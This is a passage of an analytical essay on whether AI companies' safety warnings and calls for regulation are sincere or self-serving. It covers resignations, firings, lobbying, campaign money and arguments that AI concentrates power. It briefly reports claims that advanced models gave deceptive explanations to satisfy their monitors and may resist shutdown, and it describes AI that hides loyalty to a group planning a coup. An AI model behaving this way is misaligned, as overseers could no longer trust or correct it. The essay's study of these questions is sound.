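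The most damaging evidence concerns Coxon's account of himself. On 9 September the Fox News host Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he answered, "Not at all." Two weeks later the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had tried to book him an interview that same day, and that two people with direct knowledge said the firm was working with him. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) concluded that his denial did not hold up. He had told the Washington Post only that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to spread it. That narrower claim may be true, since the firm's email dates from the day after the post.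 But if Pirate Wires' sources are right, his answer to Baier was false.

The Washington Post wrote that people who called him a plant did so "with little evidence", a phrase that the blogger Ann Althouse picked apart in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (2026). The evidence that has emerged since is of professional help with publicity. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* noted that the Pirate Wires report does not establish that he made up his warnings. The report also does not show that Anthropic had any part in them.

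Even a hostile critic, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, found Jacob Coxon's fear "heartfelt". In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel called Coxon's resignation a campaign orchestrated by effective altruists, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and whose members often worry about AI. But he thought Coxon was a long-time believer who had entered the industry and picked his moment to speak.

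If so, knowledge bias is the bigger worry. But a Wall Street Journal profile, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, supports only part of that story. Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, but a former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" on safety, and a friend had once failed to talk him out of his work by arguing that it could be dangerous.

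Coxon brought no documents. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but worried about what competition would lead it to do. So his warning was partly a forecast and partly a report of what his colleagues believed.

Selection is also a problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the danger is small but each of 1,000 AI researchers still has a 0.5% chance of resigning with a public warning. The chance that at least one does is over 99%. A single resignation is therefore weak evidence of serious danger, even if the person gave up a lot by resigning. The number of colleagues who agree is more informative.

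### Evan Hubinger and the colleagues who stayed

Some colleagues answered within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, added that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter who had interviewed Coxon, noted in a PBS interview carried by TPT that people at the company could have distanced themselves from him instead.

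They confirmed what Coxon had said about his colleagues' beliefs, so that claim no longer depends on his word. This doesn't show that the beliefs are correct, since people who already fear AI are more likely to go into alignment research, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement.

Hubinger did not risk much by agreeing with Coxon. Anthropic has talked about catastrophic risk for years, and Amodei soon said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Hubinger presumably owns shares in the company, so he may even gain if such warnings raise its value. But he also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He was admitting a problem in his own field at his own company, and it is hard to see what he would gain by inventing it.

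### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all recently expressed alarm in public. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects their posts. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Wang had signed the staff letter on pacing and guessed that 8 to 10% of frontier lab employees had signed it too. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

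OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said the breach went beyond what they had described in their open letter and that the decisions to fire them "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was given only a spoken explanation, that he had communicated wrongly with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job because he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for its Hugging Face investigation.

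The Wall Street Journal's fuller account, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives more background. A news site had published details of how OpenAI's Astra model worked. Investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who was helping METR, and asked to see the three employees' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the employees had set their messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters, and the three say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

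Wang said OpenAI had given her a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. A spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. That statement is the weakest part of OpenAI's account, though the spokeswoman may have meant that the company objected to how Wang used the access.

OpenAI has not published its findings, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. The company wants to protect its designs and avoid looking as if it punishes dissent, while the researchers have their reputations to defend. Balesni himself allowed for an innocent explanation, saying in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him wished it had just been a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

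The loss of their jobs would be evidence that their earlier warnings were sincere only if they had expected it, and Korbak's post suggests that he thought he was safe. The dismissals matter more for how to weigh what employees say from now on. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns. If he is right, anyone at OpenAI who still speaks up is taking a bigger risk and deserves more credit for it, and silence from OpenAI's staff is weaker evidence that all is well.

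### The unnamed employees in November

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It cited more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of them wanted training to stop. They also said that the most advanced systems gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

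Anonymity makes these warnings harder to weigh. It protects the speakers from being fired, so they risked less than Coxon did. It also prevents readers from finding out who holds shares, has a grudge or is trying to win an internal argument. The sources may also have influenced one another, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of two dozen independent witnesses.

Employees with shares had a financial reason to keep quiet. Anthropic's shares were trading by then, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the stock fell below its offering price for the first time that morning. The article may not have caused the fall, but it was not a story shareholders would want.

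The companies' replies are more useful than the number of sources. Anthropic said keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Both companies had strong reasons to deny a damaging story if it was wrong, but neither denied it in these replies.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

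Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, called the push for a slowdown "self-serving". According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he argued that a company which calls its technology a threat to humanity is also telling investors how powerful that technology is. A slowdown would also make it harder for Chinese and open-source rivals to catch up. Burry has a financial interest too, because he held options that pay out if AI stocks fall, as Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Anthropic's IPO Filing Changes Nothing* reported, and he advises a fund that bets on falling prices.

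The timing gives his charge some support. In early September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to win over Wall Street while reassuring governments about risk. Amodei published his call for pacing ten days later, and Anthropic filed publicly for its listing in October. But Amodei had been asking for regulation since 2023.

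Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because the focus on safety made this an "ill-advised moment". Burry replied that a delay also helped the company, by giving it more time and making the technology seem more formidable. If Burry counts both a listing and a delay as signs of self-interest, neither can be evidence for his view.

The listing documents are better evidence, because companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors. Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company wrote that a serious incident involving anyone's frontier AI could bring "public backlash" and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. That passage is about accidents rather than warnings.

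According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which drew on reporting by Politico, Anthropic also told investors in the filing that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could damage the company. It listed investigations, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions affecting its staff.

These disclosures show that the warnings carry a commercial risk, but they do not prove that the warnings hurt the company overall. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Companies have good reason to list a risk, since doing so costs little and leaving it out can be expensive. Anthropic's founders also presented the share sale as a way to help reduce the dangers of AI, so safety was part of the sales pitch.

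Amodei had answered a similar charge, that Anthropic's approach was "safety theatre", in an American television interview in November 2025. According to Delo.ua's *CEO Anthropic раскрыл риски ИИ и подходы к безопасному использованию моделей*, he said that people could already check some of the company's claims, while others would depend on the future. That is reasonable, although nobody can yet check the claims about extinction.

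Advertising is a plausible explanation for a company's warning that its product is powerful, but a poor one for a warning that the product may be hard to control. A carmaker might boast that its new model is dangerously fast, but it would not advertise that the brakes fail. Saying that an AI model can break into well-defended computers may attract customers and investors, because it shows what the model can do. Anthropic also said in its filing that models may "resist shutdown", which is a poor way to sell software to businesses that want to leave it running unsupervised.

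## What AI companies and governments have actually asked for

If calls for caution protected those already in power, most of the powerful should welcome them. Their response is easier to check than anyone's sincerity, because companies and governments leave a public record of the bills they backed, the lobbyists they paid and the candidates they supported.

### When rulers block a new technology

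Rulers have sometimes refused technology that would have made their countries richer, even though a richer country has more to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, attribute this to the political replacement effect. New technology can enrich a ruler's rivals or unsettle society, either of which makes the ruler easier to remove, and a ruler who is removed loses the tax revenue too.

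In their model, adopting a technology multiplies output, and with it the ruler's income, by a factor α. The ruler weighs that gain against the change in the chance of staying in power, and adopts the technology if

α × P(½ + μ) ≥ P(½ + γμ − (α − 1))

The left side is the gain in income times the ruler's chance of staying in power after adopting the technology. The right side is the ruler's chance of staying in power after blocking it. P keeps each chance between 0 and 1. The ruler's advantage over challengers is μ after the upheaval of adoption and γμ without it, where γ is greater than 1. The last term lowers the ruler's chance of staying in power after blocking, because citizens who miss out on the gain have a reason to look for a new ruler.

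Suppose, with invented numbers, that the technology raises output by 10% and γ is 3. A ruler with no advantage (μ = 0) gets 0.55 from adopting and 0.4 from blocking, so adopts. If μ is 0.2, adopting gives 0.77 and blocking gives 1, so the ruler blocks. If μ is 0.5, adopting gives 1.1 and blocking still gives 1, so the ruler adopts again. Rulers who face fierce competition adopt because they would probably fall otherwise, and deeply entrenched rulers adopt because they would survive anyway. Rulers between these extremes block because they are safe without the technology but could fall if they adopt it.

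Rulers are also more likely to block new technology when power is very lucrative, and less likely when a more advanced country threatens to invade. Russia illustrates both. It built hardly any railways under Tsar Nicholas I (1825–1855), whose government feared that industry would gather discontented workers in the cities and that trains would help them move around. After Russia lost the Crimean War to better-equipped enemies, his successor, Alexander II, began a large railway programme and freed the serfs. Industrial growth then brought the unrest that Nicholas's government had feared, and eventually the revolution of 1905. Acemoglu and Robinson call such readings of history "speculative", and a theory in which both weak and strong rulers adopt technology is easy to fit to a case afterwards.

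The theory is about political power. Kenneth Arrow had made a related argument about companies in 1962, that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Neither argument implies that the powerful always want caution. Under the political theory, a government would want to slow AI if its hold on power is shaky and it expects AI to help its opponents, but would promote AI if it feels secure or fears a foreign rival.

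American leaders have themselves described AI as a race against a foreign rival. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the President said "whoever wins AI, wins", and that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty regulation would lose the race to China. Official enthusiasm for AI is evidence that caution does not serve the government. But it should not reassure anyone who worries about concentrated power, since a government may also promote AI because it expects the technology to entrench its own position.

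### Studies of industry influence

Researchers who have looked for regulatory capture in AI have mostly found attempts to weaken rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials discuss), thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned industry's influence on academic research.

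Seventeen people is a small sample, and their fears are opinions about what might happen. The interviews also took place before Anthropic asked for government power to block models. The fear of lopsided rules fits part of the critics' case, because a law dealing only with catastrophe could neglect the harms that Gebru and Shoker complain about.

Researchers at AIAL, a Dublin lab, counted 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles and recorded how companies and officials justified their actions. The most common justification, found in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Companies and officials also argued for fewer rules by complaining about red tape in 15 articles and appealing to competitiveness in 12.

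The design has several weaknesses. The researchers drew 25 of the 100 articles from a pool they had collected for its coverage of capture, and the other 75 from one news agency, Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Two people read each article independently. At first they agreed completely on only 21 articles and had no finding in common on 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

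A more serious problem is that the study's list of 27 kinds of capture doesn't include support for strict rules that would shut out competitors. The nearest are companies writing standards among themselves and "ethics washing", or posing as a guardian of safety without doing much about it. A search based on this list will mainly find capture that weakens rules. The study is good evidence that the industry often argues against rules, but it doesn't show how often companies seek rules as a barrier to competitors.

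Safety work can help a company avoid regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes two ways this happens. A company can use a protective technique to put its conduct beyond the reach of existing law. For example, if it encrypts messages so that it can't read them, it has no readable copy to give an official who demands them. A company can also use safety research to influence future law. It can present the testing of AI models as a young science that its own experts understand best, so that lawmakers settle for voluntary standards.

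Yew and Judge do not say that these techniques fail to protect people. One of their examples is Amodei's response to SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill. He wrote that the immaturity of testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Here a company invokes safety to keep rules light, which is almost the reverse of what Sacks alleges. The White House accord of September 2026 could also keep rules light if Congress treats the accord's voluntary audits as a reason not to pass a law.

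### Positions on four measures

Companies' statements about particular bills are better evidence than any count of news stories, because a bill has specific wording and a company that supports it may have to comply with it. The table covers three state bills and the federal attempts at preemption, which would bar states from making their own rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

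| Measure | In favour | Against or seeking changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Elon Musk; Anthropic leaned in favour after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | Industry groups including Chamber of Progress; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead | Newsom signed it |
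| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the softened final version | a16z and the campaign network its founders finance | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after changes |
| Federal preemption (2025 onwards) | The White House, a16z, OpenAI, Google and Meta | Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium, as did 40 state attorneys general | Two attempts failed in Congress in 2025 |

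Both attempts at preemption failed because members of both parties opposed them, NOTUS reported. The prediction fits events through 2025 poorly, because most of the richest AI companies and the White House resisted binding rules or tried to override them. Anthropic was the exception.

Anthropic's record is less consistent than its admirers or critics suggest. In July 2024 it asked California's legislature to remove a planned state agency from SB 1047 and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted much of this, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he did not formally endorse it. In 2025 Clark complained that the first version of the RAISE Act was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that it did not apply to small companies. Both episodes look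 more like attempts to soften rules than attempts to use them to keep out competitors.

The pattern became less clear in 2026. By September, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella had all endorsed some kind of pacing or outside oversight. If calls for caution are spreading among the leaders, the prediction fits 2026 better than 2024. But endorsing an idea in an interview is a much weaker commitment than supporting a bill with penalties.

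### What the companies spend on lobbying

American companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) examined the individual filings and found a smaller total of $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so its figure is not strictly comparable with theirs.

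Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the AI labs. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. The older companies also lobby on taxes, copyright and much else, so their totals do not show how much they spend on AI rules.

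POGO noted that some AI companies want more oversight. Anthropic, which has asked for rules, nearly tripled its lobbying in the first half of 2026 and now outspends OpenAI. If Anthropic is sincere about those rules, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". A critic can fairly reply that a company spending this much expects something in return.

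The lobbying filings list subjects but rarely give the company's position on them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), Anthropic lobbied on chip export controls, children's online safety and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for their electricity. OpenAI's subjects included oversight of AI safety and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Nvidia also lobbied on export controls, presumably with the opposite aim from Anthropic's, since it wants to sell chips abroad.

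### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. Public First began a few months later to oppose it.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million, which it barred from use in elections; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
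| Spending for or against candidates, from filings | $37.3 million | $23.3 million, before the last weeks of the campaign |
| Wider estimates of total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The figures from filings come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The wider estimates and the results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The two kinds of total disagree about which side spent more, so neither side can simply say it was outspent. The filings leave out some spending, such as general advertising on the issue, and Public First's larger figure comes from the group itself.

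Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

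Both networks took fewer risks after that. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal election records about a week before the vote and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future put most of its later money into safe seats, so its high success rate shows little about its influence.

In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million donation to Public First Action, the nonprofit that controls the network, and said that neither gift could be used to influence an election. Many people had expected the first to pay for campaign advertisements, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money for public education lets the group spend other donors' money on candidates.

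Amodei and several of his employees also gave about $3.2 million of their own money directly to the super PACs. The network also had other large backers. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic. The law does not require such groups to name their donors, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the other donors have a stake in AI.

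The opposing donors do not fit the accusation neatly either. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups, so they can claim to speak for the challengers. Brockman is president of a company that leads the field, and he paid to defeat an author of state AI rules while his chief executive was asking for oversight. He dropped a plan to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Meta had set aside $65 million in two committees of its own, both dormant in June, according to an unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

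Sacks accuses Anthropic of working through a network of friendly groups, but Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that he himself backed Innovation Council Action, a group that planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and to spend accordingly. His complaint about Anthropic could still be true, but paying for political allies doesn't distinguish one side from the other.

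### How the US government has treated the companies

Although Trump called the danger from AI a hoax on 14 September 2026, he and his administration still showed some interest in controlling the technology. The day before, he told reporters that "we can put guardrails", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation kept testing models that companies submitted, as it had before some earlier releases. In the same series of posts as the hoax remark, Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He also said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*.

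Vice President JD Vance said he felt a "bit weird" about so many AI companies begging the government to regulate them, as Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) reported. His suspicion is reasonable, but it also shows that the government did not see the companies' requests as a favour to itself.

In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Infobae reported that the agency wanted information about safety incidents and privacy policies. The government would be unlikely to subpoena the two leading companies if it were protecting them in exchange for their obedience, as Andreessen's account would suggest. The subpoenas might be a way to punish Anthropic for its politics, but that would not easily explain the one sent to OpenAI, whose president and his wife had given $50 million,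 mainly to Republican campaigns, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

The government seems to reject general rules but want to keep its power over individual companies. A published rule limits officials as well as companies, because a company can sue officials who ignore it. If the only guardrail is a strong president, nobody can appeal against his decisions. Someone worried about concentrated power has reason to prefer the published rule, even if Anthropic helped write it.

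Other governments have not clearly favoured caution either. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted Trump's dismissal with worry in Europe and China. But AIAL's researchers noted that Britain had delayed its AI bill and that the European Commission had taken up the industry's call to "simplify" the EU's AI Act before it was fully in force. European leaders said they feared falling behind. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this kind of outside pressure makes rulers less likely to block a technology.

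### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense were in dispute over the company's limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic, which had held a defence contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and said that a private supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do.

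Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had mostly kept for businesses tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department within hours. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law. In September, Business Standard still described the Pentagon as trying to label the company a security risk.

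Anthropic gave up government business, and risked losing customers who work for the military, to keep two limits on state power. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company is an instrument of the government, or that it would do anything for official protection. The refusal also brought Anthropic some benefit, as many people admired it and Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps in the United States.

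Critics who fear a technical elite can draw the opposite lesson, that an unelected company overruled an elected government about how to defend the country, much as McBombalds did in a16z's parable. Anthropic's defenders can answer that any supplier may refuse to sell a product for a particular use, and that the department was free to buy from someone else, as it promptly did. The objection would be much stronger if Anthropic were the only possible supplier. The dispute therefore provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's proposals for regulation would shut out competitors, but it does count against the claim that the company's caution serves whoever is in office.

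### Calls from people without a stake in AI companies

Many people who want caution about AI own no part of an AI company. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October, he told AI scientists that the world needed institutions, especially international ones, to put agreed ethical principles into practice (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, October 2026). He would not profit from a rule on testing AI models, though a critic could say that, as leader of the Catholic Church, one of the world's oldest authorities, he too is defending his influence.

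The public is also cautious. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast". NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds of voters in NBC's November exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good.

These answers do not amount to support for Anthropic's proposals. People who want AI to slow down may be thinking of their jobs, their electricity bills or a nearby data centre. Sacks would say that the companies' own warnings have frightened them, which may be partly true but does not explain why so many people distrust those companies. Public opinion does show that many more people want caution than could profit from it, though it can't prove that AI is dangerous.

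### Whether Anthropic gains from rules its rivals oppose

The critics' best reply is that a rule can help one company even if most of its industry opposes it. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. Its rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the law, complaining that limits on advertising would preserve Marlboro's lead. A rule that costs every company something may still help the strongest one if it costs the others more, and the others will naturally object. Opposition from OpenAI, Meta and Google therefore does not rule out that regulation would benefit Anthropic.

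Leading AI companies could use safety to hold back competitors without any law, according to Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook. In an Associated Press story republished by the Los Angeles Times, he said they could present themselves as the safest bet for investors and chip suppliers, leaving smaller companies short of money and computing power. He called this "a wall or a moat" justified by safety.

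Some of Anthropic's requests fit this reply better than others. In its July statement, it asked for tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Both would hold back Chinese rivals and place little burden on Anthropic. It also asked for fines, compulsory independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. Those measures could restrict Anthropic as much as any other company, since few have more capable models.

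Anthropic resisted strong enforcement in 2024, when it was well behind OpenAI, and asked for it in 2026, when it was among the most valuable private companies in the world. A critic will say that it came to favour strict rules once they could protect its lead. Amodei says he changed his mind because the models had become dangerous. Anthropic's rise and the change in the models happened over the same two years, so the dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

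Better evidence would come from what Anthropic asks for in private. The amendments it sends to legislators would show whether it tries to lighten the burden on small developers or extend it to them. Its internal emails, which a government investigation or lawsuit could make public, would reveal even more. It would also help to see whether Anthropic keeps supporting strict rules if a legislature makes them harsher for the largest developers alone, or if a rival overtakes it. If it did, the charge that it wants the rules as a barrier to competitors would be much weaker.

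Economists can also study the effects of rules once they are in force. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they can track how many new developers reach the frontier, what share of its revenue each spends on compliance, and whether investors avoid newcomers because of the law. But the effect of a light disclosure law may be too small to measure, and the cost of chips could keep newcomers out regardless.

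## Whether the argument that AI concentrates power stands on its own

Lobbying records and donations show who wants a rule, but not whether AI would put too much power into a few hands. Some people who say it would, including Amodei, run the companies that might hold that power. Whether their argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it, and readers can judge it more easily without the names.

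### The argument

It has four premises:

1. Rulers and owners need many people's cooperation, and those people can refuse.
2. AI could replace most of those people.
3. Very few people may control the best AI.
4. Elections, courts, legislatures and the press work at human speed, and may be too slow to stop someone who uses AI to gain power.

If all four are true, a few people could end up deciding important matters without effective checks. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, concentrated power alone is not a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe also has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the usual corrections fail.

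A would-be dictator also needs an AI that obeys him, and distrust of it might deter him from trying to seize power, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. People who fear concentrated power are therefore worried about something different from AI escaping human control. If researchers learned to make AI do exactly what its operators want, escape would become less likely, but the operators could become more dangerous.

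### Evidence and forecasts behind the premises

History gives good evidence that rulers need cooperation. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and planned an assault on the Russian parliament building. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to carry out the assault, and the coup collapsed on its third day. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters who may desert them.

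A hypothetical example shows why the size of that coalition matters. Suppose an order fails if anyone refuses it, and each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing. If the order needs 1,000 people, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. If it needs only ten, the chance is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

Much of that difference comes from assuming that each person decides independently, but soldiers watch one another and follow their officers. If the 1,000 people serve in 20 units, and each unit does whatever its commander decides, only 20 decisions matter and the order succeeds about 82% of the time. If everyone follows one general, it succeeds 99% of the time, and replacing 990 of them with machines doesn't change those odds. Rulers also pick people they expect to obey, and an order can usually be carried out despite a few refusals. Most armies could tolerate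 the ten or so refusals expected among the 1,000 people in the example. But refusal can spread once one unit's defection convinces others that the plan will fail.

Needing fewer people still makes a ruler safer in most of these cases, but often by much less than in the example. The few who remain may also realise that any one of them could stop the plan, and demand a lot in return for their loyalty.

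The claim that AI could replace most of these people is partly an observation but mostly a forecast. Large undertakings have always needed large workforces. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Some of that work has begun to change. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that within two years AI models had gone from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. But no government has yet replaced its army or its civil service with AI, and Amodei noted that the drones in the war in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous.

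Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so control of the best AI is already concentrated in one sense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. This figure measures market share, and customers can switch between the three. The claim that one developer will pull so far ahead that nobody can check its power is a forecast.

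Examples of slow institutions are easy to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The law required at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. But institutions can also act quickly when the injured party has good lawyers. A federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic within weeks of the company suing.

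AI is forecast to bring change much faster than these institutions can keep up with. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They argue that once AI does as much research as people do, a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. In their illustration, if the years from 1925 to 2025 were compressed into ten, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. At the same rate, the two years between elections to the US House of Representatives would bring as much change as twenty years do now.

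They don't expect every field to speed up equally, because some experiments are slow or expensive no matter who designs them. Their forecast also depends on recent trends in computing and algorithms continuing. But some increase is plausible on weaker assumptions, and courts and legislatures would have trouble keeping up even if it were much smaller than they forecast.

### Seizure of power by a small group

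In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave the most detailed account of how AI could suddenly concentrate power. They worry about three situations, with different people likely to attempt a coup in each.

| Situation | Who could exploit it | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Military or government AI openly obeys one person | A head of state or a senior official | Train the AI to follow the law and refuse illegal orders |
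| AI hides its loyalty to a person or group | Company executives or engineers, or a foreign intelligence service | Outside audits and strict security inside the company |
| Only a few people can use the strongest AI | Company executives, or officials with special access | Give legislators and auditors access too |

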